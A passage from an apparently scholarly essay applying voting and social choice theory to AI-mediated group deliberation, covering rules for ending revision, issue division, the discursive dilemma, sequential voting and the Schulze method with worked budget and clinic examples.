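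Chung and Duggan prove that constructive discussion always ends if the list of positions is finite and each argument ranks them consistently. A mediator could apply the restriction by keeping a public record of the best position each argument has justified. But the result depends on the order of the arguments. The family ends up with whichever car is best on the last argument to run out, so a different order could have led to the minivan or the sports car. Whoever decides which objection to take up next can choose between them.

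Debate follows the same rule, but two people with exactly opposite preferences take turns choosing the position and the argument. Suppose the wife ranks the sports car first, the sedan second and the minivan last, and the husband ranks them the other way round. The wife starts by proposing the minivan because it is cheap. Although the minivan is her last choice, proposing it now uses up the only argument that could have produced it at the end. The husband likewise proposes the sports car, his last choice, because of its performance. Only the argument from fuel economy is left, and it leads to the sedan.

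The two people in effect take turns crossing arguments off a list, each removing those that would help the other most and leaving the one in the middle. The starting point doesn't matter, because an unused argument can replace any car with the one it ranks first. With an odd number of arguments, the unique result is the median of the cars they rank first, ordered by either person's preferences. With an even number, the person who speaks first may have a slight advantage.

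This result holds only for exactly two opposed sides, so it doesn't cover A, B and C, who disagree in three directions. It also depends on what counts as a separate argument. If the family split performance into acceleration, top speed and handling, and the sports car were best on each, three of the five arguments would favour it and the debate would end there. An AI mediator that sorts participants' comments into a list of distinct arguments would make this kind of decision.

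### A fixed number of rounds

A round limit is simpler and ends revision whatever people prefer. The Habermas Machine experiments used one. But the last draft may be chosen only because it came last, as in the original cycle among (4,0), (3,1) and (5,3). Requiring a minimum number of wins doesn't solve this, since an option in Fiorina and Plott's experiments could beat five rivals and still lose to the next.

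A known limit also makes it valuable to be the one who makes the last proposal. Suppose (3,1) is the current proposal and one participant may propose an alternative before voting ends. If that participant is A, A can win C's vote for about (0.8, 1.7). If it is B, B can win C's vote for about (7.2, 1.7). In either case, the proposer ends up less than 2 million from their ideal point.

Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo studied the advantage of proposing last in a 2006 model with a fixed number of rounds and a known order of proposers. *Dynamic Legislative Policy Making* (Duggan and Kalandrakis, 2007) describes the last round as a vote between the final proposal and the one already on the floor. When the group is dividing up benefits and enough members can make proposals, the last proposer has almost dictatorial power. The previous section showed that a known deadline can also help a mediator that makes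 every proposal.

Choosing the last proposer by lot would give every proposer an equal chance at the advantage, though one would still end up with it. The operator should also fix the number of rounds before seeing the question, so that nobody can pick the number that produces a favoured draft.

### Stopping at the first majority

Another simple rule is to stop as soon as a majority supports a proposal. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) simulated such a process in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*. Each simulated agent starts alone with an ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming. A mediator repeatedly picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise sentence to them. Agents that accept it form a new coalition, and the process stops when one coalition contains a majority.

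A language model, GPT-3.5, wrote both the ideal sentences and the compromises. Another program turned every sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that the researchers could measure how similar two sentences were in meaning by the distance between their lists. In the basic version, an agent accepts a compromise that is closer to its ideal sentence than a fixed status quo is. Other versions represent flexibility by letting agents accept some worse proposals. Briman and colleagues ran groups of 10 to 1,000 agents and compared several ways of drafting.

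| How the mediator drafted each compromise | Average number of proposals before a majority formed |
|---|---|
| Wrote ten sentences and used the best, with three different prompts | 4.8, 5.1 and 5.5 |
| Wrote one sentence | 7.5 |
| Wrote a random sentence | 41.8 |

Writing ten sentences instead of one reduced the number of proposals by 26 to 36 per cent. The reduction compared with random sentences was much larger, but it mainly shows that a compromise should be related to what people want. There was no human facilitator for comparison, and no person read or voted on any of the sentences.

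Some runs went past 10,000 proposals without producing a majority when agents accepted only improvements and a coalition's members could leave only if enough of them approved the move. Runs converged under every other combination of settings. A rule meant to keep coalitions together can therefore delay agreement, even when a mediator writes the drafts.

The simulation ended as soon as a majority formed, so it also can't show whether that majority would have stayed together. Suppose A, B and C used this process and the status quo was bad enough for all of them to accept any reasonable compromise. The halfway compromise would be (4,0) for A and B, (2,4) for A and C, and (6,4) for B and C. Whichever pair the mediator approached first would settle the budget. In the simulation, the mediator picks one coalition partly at random and then the coalition closest to it. A and B are closest to each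 other, so C would be left out whenever the mediator started with either of them.

### Voting on the status quo last

A round limit or a first-majority rule is less dangerous if the group votes between the result and the original status quo before adopting it. This is the backward agenda from Wilson's experiments, and its outcome can only be the status quo or something in the status quo's win set. This holds whether voters are myopic or sophisticated, because nothing follows the last vote and everyone can choose the option they prefer.

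The rule stops the convenor from using (2,2) to reach (9,6). If the last vote is against the original budget, (4,0), then (9,6) can still beat (2,2), but A and B reject (9,6) in the last vote and the group keeps (4,0).

The convenor can still get about (8.7, 3.9) with the votes of B and C. That budget is 9.5 million away from A's ideal point, compared with 4 million for the status quo. The rule prevents a result that a majority likes less than the status quo, but it doesn't protect a minority.

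A final vote also gives weak protection when the status quo is bad. If the group starts at (12,1), the vote doesn't block (9,6), because A and C both prefer (9,6). The rule doesn't limit how many drafts the group considers before the vote, so the group needs a separate limit on rounds.

In the Habermas Machine experiments, the last vote was between two drafts, so a group could choose one even if most of its members would rather issue neither. A final vote between the winning statement and no statement would let them reject it.

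### Barring small changes

If people keep reopening a decision for minor gains, it seems sensible to require every proposal to differ from the current budget by some minimum distance. This rule can stabilize (4,0), because the budgets that beat it are all fairly close to it.

The budgets that beat (4,0) are not close enough to it for a modest rule to work. The furthest is at about (10.4, 3.2), 7.2 million away, so the rule would have to bar every change smaller than that to make (4,0) safe. That is nearly the distance between A's and B's ideal points, so the rule would exclude most of the budgets anyone might consider.

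A weaker rule could make things worse by replacing a small change with a large one. Suppose a proposal must differ from the current budget, (4,0), by at least 5 million. The rule blocks (3,1), a modest compromise, but allows (9,3), which is 5.8 million away and wins the votes of B and C.

Some budgets need less protection. The budget (4,3) is equally far from all three ideal points, and every budget that beats it is within about 4.5 million of it, so a 5 million rule would keep it in place. But the same rule would prevent some improvements that all three participants want, such as cutting parks by 2 million if the budget were (4,10).

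With written statements, someone also has to decide how to measure a change. Adding the word "not" barely changes the length of a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so a rule based on word count would treat it as a minor change. If the model instead judges whether a change is important, it regains some of the discretion the rule was supposed to remove.

### Requiring more than a majority

Raising the number of votes needed to change the status quo makes cycles harder to form. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that, under standard assumptions about preferences, at least one option is unbeaten whenever the required share of votes exceeds m/(m+1), where m is the number of issues. The required share must therefore exceed one-half with one issue and two-thirds with two.

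Suppose a group of nine has three people at each of the ideal points of A, B and C. Under simple majority rule, five votes are enough, so any two camps can replace the current budget. They can still do so if the rules require six votes, exactly two-thirds. If the rules require seven, two camps also need someone from the third. No budget inside the triangle between the ideal points can then lose, because any change makes at least one whole camp worse off.

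This stability also protects many budgets that aren't reasonable compromises. If the group starts at (0,0), A's camp likes the status quo best and can keep it indefinitely, even if the other six people all want to spend money. If the group starts at (8,0), B's camp can do the same. Under this requirement, the group can still leave (12,1), since everyone prefers (4,0), but if it starts at any budget inside the triangle, it stays there.

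Greenberg's threshold rises with the number of issues, and with ten issues it is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1988 that a threshold of about 64 per cent prevents cycles, however many issues there are, if people prefer options closer to their ideal points and those points are spread out without forming separate clusters. In a group of 200 with ten issues, this means 128 votes, compared with 182 under Greenberg's rule.

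Caplin and Nalebuff's result assumes a continuous spread of opinion, so it suits large groups better than groups of nine. The three camps violate its conditions. An operator who doesn't know how opinion is distributed can't be sure that 64 per cent will be enough, and learning the distribution may be one reason for holding the discussion.

Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, found that a higher threshold can even make fewer policies last. A higher threshold leaves fewer coalitions able to overturn any given policy, but it also protects whatever the group might adopt next. People who kept a policy because they feared further changes may now feel safe enough to replace it.

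### The value of leaving a decision open

The prospect of further revision can restrain whoever writes the proposals, though all these rules treat it as a problem. *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010) studies a group in which only one member, the agenda-setter, may make proposals. After a proposal passes, the setter may propose another change, and the process stops once the setter can't or won't change the result. The session also has a small chance of ending after each round for some outside reason.

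Diermeier and Fong give an example in which three people divide 10 dollars. The first is the setter, and the status quo is (3,3,4). If the group can decide only once, the setter proposes (7,3,0), and the proposal passes because the second person loses nothing. If the setter is likely to get another turn, the second person votes no, because accepting would leave the third person with nothing to lose, and the setter could then propose (10,0,0) with that person's support. The second person therefore protects the third person's share to keep their own. The setter can then get no more than (4,3,3), and would do better under a rule against reconsideration.

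The same thing can happen with the three budgets in the original cycle. Suppose only the mediator can propose a budget, and it ranks (5,3) first and (4,0) last. The group starts at (4,0), and the participants look ahead.

| Rounds available | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One | (3,1) | A and C prefer it to (4,0) |
| Two | (5,3) | B and C prefer it to (3,1), which they would get in the last round |
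| No known last round | (4,0) | A and B refuse to start a process that leads to (5,3) |

A would accept (3,1) if it were final. But the mediator would then propose (5,3), B and C would support it, and A would be worse off than at the start. A's best response is therefore to refuse the first change, so the group keeps (4,0) without anyone having to limit the number of rounds.

A known last round guarantees that the discussion ends, but it makes the mediator harder to restrain because the mediator can plan around a final offer. Without a known last round, careful voters have a reason to refuse the first step, but nothing guarantees that everyone will stop proposing changes.

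The group could get some of both by closing the discussion at random, with a published probability. In the budget example, A would gain about 0.8 million if the process stopped at (3,1) and lose about 1.8 million if it continued to (5,3). If A weighs these amounts by their probabilities, A refuses (3,1) whenever the chance of another round is above about 31 per cent. Tossing a coin after each round and stopping on tails would therefore keep (4,0) in place while allowing two rounds on average.

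The 10-dollar example needs a greater chance of another round. If that chance were only 60 per cent, the setter could offer (2,8,0). The second person would have a 40 per cent chance of keeping 8 dollars, worth 3.2 dollars on average, and would accept even though the setter meant to take the money back. Once the chance of another round exceeds 70 per cent, this kind of bribe fails, because even an offer of all 10 dollars would be worth less than 3 dollars on average. At 70 per cent, the discussion would last about 3.3 rounds on average if the setter kept making proposals, compared with two for the coin toss.

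The restraint depends on other conditions too. Diermeier and Fong's main results require that amounts come in indivisible units, such as whole dollars, and that people respond only to the current status quo, not to how the group reached it. In some equilibria, a setter who chooses some proposals at random eventually gets everything. Diermeier and Fong argue that these equilibria disappear if the group must first vote on whether to discuss the matter, and a mediator could easily allow such a vote.

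Other models with a changing status quo give mixed results. Duggan and Kalandrakis describe one by David Baron in which a legislature deciding a single issue gradually moves to the median voter's ideal point. In another, Kalandrakis found that a proposer could have the dictatorial power that McKelvey described, even though everyone looked ahead, so leaving a decision open doesn't always restrain a proposer.

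Anesi and Seidmann model a group that has no final vote and in which several people may be able to make proposals. A decision becomes final when everyone entitled to propose a change has either declined to do so or failed. They cite evidence that the European Union's Council of Ministers makes more than 80 per cent of its decisions without a final vote. In the model, a chair who can set the order of proposers affects the result only through the order used at the initial status quo.

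But if A, B and C can all propose any of the three budgets, their model has no equilibrium of the kind they study, in which nobody chooses at random. In the table above, the process stops at (4,0) partly because the mediator never wants to propose a return from (5,3) to (4,0). If the participants can propose that return themselves, waiting for them to run out of objections is not a reliable way to end the process.

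Foresight matters most. If the people dividing 10 dollars were myopic, they would accept (7,3,0) and then (10,0,0), and reconsideration would help the setter take everything. Committee members in experiments often look ahead, but people answering a mediator's drafts may have little idea what it will propose next. For them, a final vote between the last draft and the original status quo is a safer restraint on the mediator than foresight. Even if A and C had accepted (3,1) without looking ahead, A and B could reject (5,3) in the last vote and keep (4,0).

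## Dividing a decision into issues

The rules for ending revision don't specify which questions the group votes on, so somebody has to choose them. Under issue-by-issue voting, that choice matters a great deal. A, B and C settle on (4,0) because they vote on buses and parks separately, and they stay there without anyone exercising discretion. But dividing the same decision another way leads to a different budget. And when the issues depend on one another, separate majorities can approve decisions that can't all be carried out.

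### Two ways to divide one budget

Suppose the group votes on total spending, and then on how much more buses should get than parks. These two figures determine both budgets. The table shows each participant's preferred figures under the old division and the new one.

| Issue | A | B | C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Parks | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total spending | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
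| Buses minus parks | 0 | 8 | −4 | 0 |

A total of 8 million and a difference of zero mean 4 million each for buses and parks, so the stable outcome is now (4,4). No motion that changes only the total or only the difference can pass. A and B both prefer (4,0), which is 4 million from each of their ideal points, while (4,4) is 5.7 million away. But moving to (4,0) would change both the total and the difference, so the motion is out of order. C gains from the new division because the outcome is now 4 million from C's ideal point instead of 8.

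The participants' preferences have not changed, and asking "How much should we spend, and how should we split it?" sounds as neutral as asking about buses and parks in turn.

Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, illustrate the problem with an example from university hiring. A department might first decide how senior the new colleague should be, and then choose between a theorist and an empiricist. Or it might first choose between someone who asks big questions and someone who works on applied problems, and then between left and right. Both pairs of issues could describe the same differences among the candidates, yet lead to different appointments. Feld and Grofman suspect that some haggling over procedure in faculty meetings comes from a tacit understanding of this.

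They also worked out how far the choice of issues can move the outcome. In both divisions of the budget, the two motions move the outcome at right angles to each other on the graph. For three people, the stable outcomes of all such divisions form a loop of circular arcs inside the triangle between the ideal points. In the budget example, the loop passes through (4,0), (6.4,3.2), (4,4) and (1.6,3.2). The choice of issues alone can therefore put the bus budget anywhere from 1.6 to 6.4 million and the parks budget anywhere from zero to 4 million.

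This is a wide range, but much narrower than the whole map. Feld and Grofman prove that with m issues at right angles, the outcome is never further from the centre of the yolk than √m times its radius, which is about 3.5 million here. The limit is looser when the issues overlap, as total spending and bus spending do. With two issues at an angle of 60 degrees, the limit is 2 radii instead of 1.4. In a large group with a small yolk, the division makes little difference, and Feld and Grofman think its effects "might be better tolerated than fought", but groups of five have more reason to worry about them.

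Voting on the division won't necessarily solve the problem. One division leads to (1.6,3.2), which beats (4,0) with the votes of A and C. But (4,4) beats (1.6,3.2) with the votes of B and C, and (4,0) beats (4,4) with the votes of A and B. Feld and Grofman report that the possible outcomes always cycle in this way when there are three voters, which is Riker's objection in another form.

None of this supports the coherence case, because each division produces a stable budget. But it makes the power to define the issues more valuable, because a mediator that read everyone's opinions before choosing the division could pick its favorite point on the loop and then apply issue-by-issue voting scrupulously.

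### A clinic, a bus line and no tax rise

Issue-by-issue voting has a more serious problem when the facts link the issues. Suppose a town has 4 million to spare, and a clinic and a bus line would cost 3 million each. The town can afford either one but would have to raise taxes to build both. Three residents vote on three proposals: build the clinic, build the bus line, and don't raise taxes. The town can carry out any two of these, but not all three.

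| | Clinic | Bus line | No tax rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resident 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resident 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each resident has a workable plan, but each proposal passes by two votes to one, and the town cannot carry out all three. The result is stable because every vote would come out the same way if repeated. Rules that stop cycling therefore don't guarantee that the decisions fit together, and the coherence case is right about the risk of contradictory packages.

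Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit call this kind of problem the discursive dilemma. Sometimes a group can't follow its majority on every item and also hold a consistent set of positions. In *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, Pettit (2024) gives a political example in which a cabinet committee votes to keep taxes at their current level, raise defence spending and raise other spending, although the government has promised not to borrow. He adds that majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. He and List proved in 2002 that it affects a wide range of rules that count the votes on each item separately.

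A higher threshold avoids the contradiction, but it can also block every proposal. Nobody with a workable plan can accept more than two of the three proposals, so if each needs the support of more than two-thirds of the residents, the three can never all pass. In this example, each has exactly two-thirds, so all of them fail. If rejecting "no tax rise" means approving one, the town raises taxes and builds nothing. If it means leaving taxes undecided, the group reaches no decision at all.

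### Packages that nobody voted for

A package can be possible and still have little support. Suppose the three proposals are a clinic, a bus line and a library, and the town could build all three by raising taxes steeply. Each resident votes for two of the projects, and the three possible pairs are equally popular. All three projects pass, but no resident voted for all three.

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that when people vote yes or no on three propositions, the winning combination can receive the fewest votes of all eight combinations. The paper also examines the votes of 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County on the 28 propositions on California's 1990 ballot. None of them voted on the winning side every time. Twenty-eight yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers, or roughly 150 for each voter, so this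 result is less surprising than it sounds.

How much this matters depends on whether people's preferences link the issues. If each resident judges each project on its own merits, everyone gets their way on two projects out of three, which is a reasonable compromise. But suppose every resident would prefer any other combination to all three projects, because of the steep tax rise. Voting on the projects separately then passes all three, which is everyone's last choice. In 2000, Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou examined this problem in referendums.

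The ballot causes much of the trouble. A resident who wants the clinic only if the library fails cannot express that on the ballot, and has to guess how the library vote will go before voting on the clinic. Discussion beforehand would help residents guess, and a mediator that collected conditional preferences in prose could help more. Neither would remove the contradiction in the original clinic example, where all the residents know what they want but the package is still impossible.

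### Deciding the reasons first

One remedy is to vote on the reasons for a decision and derive the decision from those votes. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious and the protection would be effective.

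| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the employees vote only on the pay rise, they keep it. If a chairperson has them vote on each reason and announces the conclusion that follows from the results, they give it up, although two of the three think they shouldn't.

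Pettit favours voting on the reasons where that is feasible, because it makes the group answerable for what it does. An outsider can ask this workforce why it gave up the pay rise, test the reasons and hold the group to them next time. If the employees had voted only on the pay rise, asking why would be pointless, because the majority's view of the danger and the protection would support the opposite decision.

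Pettit acknowledges that the procedure can give awkward results. Suppose a court should order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts neither. Two judges favour a retrial, but only one accepts each ground, so a court that votes on the grounds separately denies it. Pettit suggests that the court could revise one of its votes, treat the two grounds as a single question, or dismiss a ground only if every judge rejects it. These suggestions are sensible, but the court has to choose between them, and its choice can decide the case.

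Voting on the reasons also tempts people to misreport their views. Employee A can save the pay rise by claiming that the danger isn't serious. Dietrich and List's *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* finds that this procedure is more open to manipulation than voting on the conclusion, and is strategy-proof only when people care about getting the reasons right. If they care only about the outcome, both procedures lead to the same judgements in equilibrium.

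Someone who controls the agenda can reverse a group's conclusion, without misreporting anything, by having the group vote on the reasons instead. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose board would vote two to one that prices will not rise. The chair wants the opposite judgement, so he replaces that question with two others. The board agrees by two to one that the economy will grow, and by a different two-to-one majority that growth implies inflation. Together, these judgements commit the board to the view that prices will rise.

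Dietrich identifies two properties central to protecting a voting rule from such tricks. The result on each item depends only on the votes on that item, and the group's full set of judgements always matches the set that some member holds. With almost any agenda of more than two items, only a dictatorship has both properties. The exception is a series of statements such as "prices will rise by at most 2 per cent", "by at most 3 per cent" and so on, where majority voting reproduces the judgements of the median member. The bus budget on its own works the same way. Most real agendas don't have this form, and Dietrich concludes that almost all the rules researchers have proposed are vulnerable, though to different degrees.

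In the clinic example, the residents have three proposals with equal standing and no agreed premises from which a conclusion follows, so it isn't clear which votes should come first. Treating "no tax rise" and "build the clinic" as the premises would rule out the bus line, while treating the clinic and the bus line as the premises would force a tax rise.

### Binding later votes to earlier ones

A group can avoid contradictions by deciding the proposals one at a time and treating each decision as binding. If an earlier decision rules out a later proposal, that proposal fails no matter how much support it has. The clinic, the bus line and the tax pledge can be decided in six different orders, and the result depends on which comes last.

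| Proposal taken last | Resulting package | Whose plan it is |
|---|---|---|
| No tax rise | Clinic, bus line and a tax rise | Resident 1's |
| Bus line | Clinic and no tax rise | Resident 2's |
| Clinic | Bus line and no tax rise | Resident 3's |

Whoever sets the order chooses the package, although the residents never end up with an impossible one. The proposal that comes last always loses, even though two out of three residents support it, whereas in the knockout among three budgets the option that entered last always won.

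List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, shows that the order of votes can even produce a result that everyone opposes. In one example, a government of three considers raising spending on education, health care and defence. Each member supports a different pair of increases, and none of them wants a tax rise. They all agree that the government could afford two increases without higher taxes, but not three. If it first rejects the tax rise, it can then approve the increases for education and health care, but must turn down the one for defence. If it votes on the three spending proposals first, all of them pass, and it must raise taxes even though every member opposes doing so.

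List proves that the order of voting can reverse a decision in this way if and only if the group's majority views contradict one another. He also proves that no rule can always avoid this if it counts everyone's views equally, allows any consistent set of individual views, decides each item by the votes on that item, and always reaches a complete decision. Voting in sequence gives the group a consistent set of decisions, but the final result hides the contradiction.

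Fixing the order in advance doesn't remove the incentive to vote strategically. Suppose the residents vote on the clinic first, then the bus line, then the tax pledge. If everyone votes honestly, both projects pass and taxes rise. Resident 3 can prevent the tax rise by voting against the bus line, and has a reason to do so if they would rather lose the bus line than pay higher taxes.

The order of questions can also change what one person thinks. In another of List's examples, someone is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives, which would make compulsory national service unjustifiable, and also that national service reduces crime, which would make it justifiable. If they start with freedom and stand by each conclusion they reach, they end up against national service, and if they start with crime, they end up in favour. Neither order requires an invalid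 inference. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses this model to explain why the presentation of a choice can affect people's decisions. A mediator that leads participants through the arguments one at a time therefore has some influence over their opinions, as well as over the package that emerges from the votes.

A group that accepts sequential voting can at least prevent the mediator from choosing the order. A clerk can draw the order by lot, which gives each of the three packages an equal chance. A fixed convention, such as taking the most expensive proposal first, is easier to apply but may favour the same people every time.

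### Repairing a package or voting on it whole

Binding decisions protect whichever proposals happened to come first. Pettit's 2024 chapter describes a procedure that leaves every decision open to revision. The group votes on each item and keeps a record. When a new decision contradicts the record, the group votes on which of the conflicting decisions to reconsider, including the new one, and then votes on that item again. If it can't agree on an item, or refuses to change its vote, it tries again.

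In the clinic example, this could go on for some time. Resident 1 wants to drop the tax pledge, resident 2 the bus line and resident 3 the clinic, so the vote on what to reconsider is a three-way tie, and the procedure needs a rule for breaking it.

Ties are less likely in a larger group, where it would be enough to drop the proposal with the fewest votes. Suppose 60 residents vote, with 25 sharing the views of resident 1, 20 those of resident 2 and 15 those of resident 3. The clinic gets 45 votes, the bus line 40 and the tax pledge 35. This rule drops the tax pledge and leaves resident 1's plan, which had more supporters at the start than either of the other two plans. The 35 residents who wanted no tax rise are a majority and have a fair complaint. But the clinic and the bus line also had majorities, so dropping either of them would have given more people the same complaint.

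Voting on whole packages avoids the need for repairs, because the organizers can leave impossible combinations off the ballot. Brams and colleagues discuss letting people vote directly for combinations, either by approving as many as they like or by ranking them, with points for each position. People can reasonably compare the eight combinations of three yes-or-no proposals, but nobody could rank the 268 million on the 1990 California ballot. Somebody has to prepare a shortlist, which again gives the drafter power, and majorities can still cycle among the packages on it.

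The group needs packages only for proposals that depend on one another. If the clinic, the bus line and the tax pledge are three items on a list of ten, it can choose among the seven possible combinations of those three and vote on the other seven items separately. This keeps the ballot manageable, but someone has to know which proposals are interdependent.

### Who finds the contradictions

This is the strongest argument in the coherence case. A clerk can draw lots, count votes and drop the least popular item, but following these rules won't reveal that the town can't afford both a clinic and a bus line without raising taxes. The proposals may come up months apart, in different words and from different people. Pettit notes that the danger of contradiction grows as a continuing body makes more decisions, because each new decision could conflict with more earlier ones. He also doubts that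 discussion will make members' views compatible when they settle linked issues at different times.

He sets a modest standard. A decision-making body can overlook a contradiction that is hard to spot, but it should be willing and able to correct one when somebody points it out. He doesn't apply this standard to informal public discussions, where people exchange reasons without deciding anything. A mediator whose statements bind nobody therefore has less need of a contradiction-checker than one that helps a council set its budget. Even so, a single statement that promised all three of the residents' proposals would be a poor one.

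Pointing out a contradiction is a different task from resolving it. In Pettit's account, a group may authorize one member, or an outsider, to do both, or it may let anyone point out a contradiction and then vote on what to change. A mediator could work in the second way, searching the record for conflicts and reporting them while a published rule determines what happens next. Finding the conflict in the clinic example takes some understanding of the proposals. Choosing between the clinic, the bus line and the tax pledge doesn't require the mediator's judgement, and a mediator that makes this choice has the same power as one that sets the order of voting.

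Some of the searching is mechanical too. If the proposals come with costs, a spreadsheet can show that 3 million plus 3 million is more than 4 million. If someone has written the proposals and the links between them in logical form, an ordinary program can check every combination, even with 28 items. The mediator needs judgement to translate prose into that form and to decide what the facts are. "Protect the high street's shops" and "close the high street to cars" may or may not conflict, depending on how customers travel. The bus line might cost less than 3 million, or a grant might pay for it.

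Participants can reasonably dispute links of this kind. List's model allows for this by treating "if we increase all three kinds of spending, we must raise taxes" as a proposition that members may accept or reject like any other. A group could likewise vote on a link the mediator reports before acting on it. A vote can't change what the town can afford, so it would be better to put questions of cost to whoever keeps the accounts.

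The clinic example also shows that checking proposals two at a time can miss a conflict, since any two of the three proposals are compatible but all three together are impossible. A list of 28 proposals contains 378 pairs but 3,276 sets of three. If a checker wrongly reported a conflict in 1 per cent of those sets, it would raise about 33 false alarms, and participants might soon start to ignore it.

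How well language models would do this job has to be tested, because voting theory doesn't cover it. List's and Dietrich's formal models take the logical links between propositions as given. A good test would plant known contradictions in realistic sets of proposals, including some that involve three or more items, and count both the contradictions a model misses and the false ones it reports. It should score arithmetic, wording and disputed facts separately, because a model that does well on arithmetic may still do badly on disputed facts. It should also check whether the errors favor one side. A model that readily found conflicts with tax cuts but overlooked conflicts with new spending would influence the outcome even if it never chose a package.

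The consequences of such errors depend on what happens when a conflict is reported. If the report automatically removes a proposal, one false alarm can block a decision that a majority supports. If it only leads to a vote on whether the conflict is real, the group loses a few minutes. Missed contradictions are harder to guard against, but if participants can report conflicts on the same terms as the mediator, the group doesn't have to rely on the model to notice everything.

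## Choosing among a mediator's drafts with a fixed counting rule

A group can close the list of drafts, have everyone rank all of them, and count the rankings by a rule published in advance. This removes the power that comes from choosing the order of the votes. The rule must be able to pick a winner when the majorities form a cycle. Several rules can, including Markus Schulze's, which the Habermas Machine uses.

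### The Schulze method with nine participants

Suppose nine participants rank three drafts, P, Q and R.

| Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 3 | Q | R | P |
| 2 | R | P | Q |

P beats Q by 6 votes to 3, Q beats R by 7 to 2, and R beats P by 5 to 4, so the majorities form a cycle. As with the three budgets, the draft that enters a knockout last wins.

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
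|---|---|---|
| P beats Q | R beats P | R |
| Q beats R | P beats Q | P |
| R beats P | Q beats R | Q |

The Schulze method also counts indirect victories. A path from one draft to another is a chain in which each draft beats the next, and its strength is the smallest number of votes for the winner in any of those victories. One draft finishes above another if its strongest path to the other draft is stronger than the strongest path back.

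| Comparison | Strongest path | Strongest path back | Finishes higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | P→Q, strength 6 | Q→R→P, strength 5 | P |
| P and R | P→Q→R, strength 6 | R→P, strength 5 | P |
| Q and R | Q→R, strength 7 | R→P→Q, strength 5 | Q |

P wins. Five people prefer R to P, but that is the narrowest majority in the cycle, and with three drafts the method in effect ignores the narrowest one. A draft that beats every other always wins, because no path leads back to it. A clerk can do the whole calculation, although the rules should also include a way to break ties, such as drawing lots.

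Participants can still gain by misreporting their rankings. If the three people who like Q best put R first and Q second, R beats both of the other drafts by 5 to 4 and wins. They prefer R to P, so the false ranking gives them a better result. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, lists robustness to strategic voting among the designers' reasons for choosing the Schulze method, but this example shows that the method isn't immune to it.

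### What the drafter can still decide

The mediator keeps considerable power if it writes the list. Leaving off one draft can change which of the others wins.

| Drafts on the list | Winner |
|---|---|
| P, Q and R | P |
| P and R | R, by 5 to 4 |
| Q and R | Q, by 7 to 2 |
| P and Q | P, by 6 to 3 |

A mediator that knew these rankings could produce any of the three results without tampering with the count. To make R win, for instance, it would only have to leave out Q, which would have lost anyway. The participants would see an honest majority vote between P and R and have no reason to suspect that a third draft mattered.

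A better counting rule can't stop a mediator from influencing the result through its choice of drafts. When majorities cycle among three drafts, a majority prefers some other draft to whichever one the rule selects. If the third draft is removed, any rule that follows the majority between two drafts must select that other draft instead. Drafting is therefore the agenda power that the mediator keeps after the group has fixed the ballot, the counting rule and the closing time.

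A mediator could also try to manipulate the list by adding drafts. Suppose it replaces P with two almost identical versions, and P's four supporters divide equally between them. If only first choices counted, Q would win with three votes. The Schulze method prevents this through a property called independence of clones. If every participant ranks the two versions next to each other, one of them still wins. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule with this property so that very similar drafts would not split the vote.

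Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, point out that the protection fails easily, because it covers only drafts that everyone ranks side by side, and two drafts that differ by a sentence may not qualify. They also give an example where the property does harm. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable. The count then treats the 99 as one, so the insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it.

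### Letting participants add drafts

The simplest remedy is to let participants add their own drafts to the list. If the mediator offers only P and R, anyone who wants Q can add it. Online platforms such as Polis and Remesh already work partly this way, with users writing statements and rating one another's.

This breaks the mediator's monopoly, but the result still depends on which drafts are on the list. Someone who likes P best has a reason to submit Q, because adding Q changes the winner from R to P. Submitting last therefore gives the same kind of advantage as making the last proposal before a round limit, unless the drafts stay hidden until the deadline. A long list is also tiring to rank, so someone will eventually want a way to shorten it.

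### A guarantee about the whole list

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule for composing the list itself, developed to summarize many free-form opinions in a short slate of statements. Its standard is balanced justified representation. Suppose *n* participants receive a slate of *k* statements, and each participant is assigned to one statement, with the numbers as equal as possible. The slate meets the standard unless, for some rating level, there is a group of at least *n*/*k* people who would all rate the same possible statement at or above that level and all rate their assigned statements below it.

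With nine participants and a slate of three statements, the guarantee applies to any group of three or more. Suppose the three people who rank Q first rate it 7 out of 7 and would rate no other statement above 4. A slate without Q would then violate the guarantee, so the mediator could not leave Q out to let R win. The two people who like R best are too small a group for the guarantee to cover, but it would cover them if the slate had five statements.

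To produce such a slate, the model first looks for the statement whose third-strongest supporter likes it as much as possible. It assigns the statement's three strongest supporters to it, sets them aside, and repeats the search with the other six people and then with the last three.

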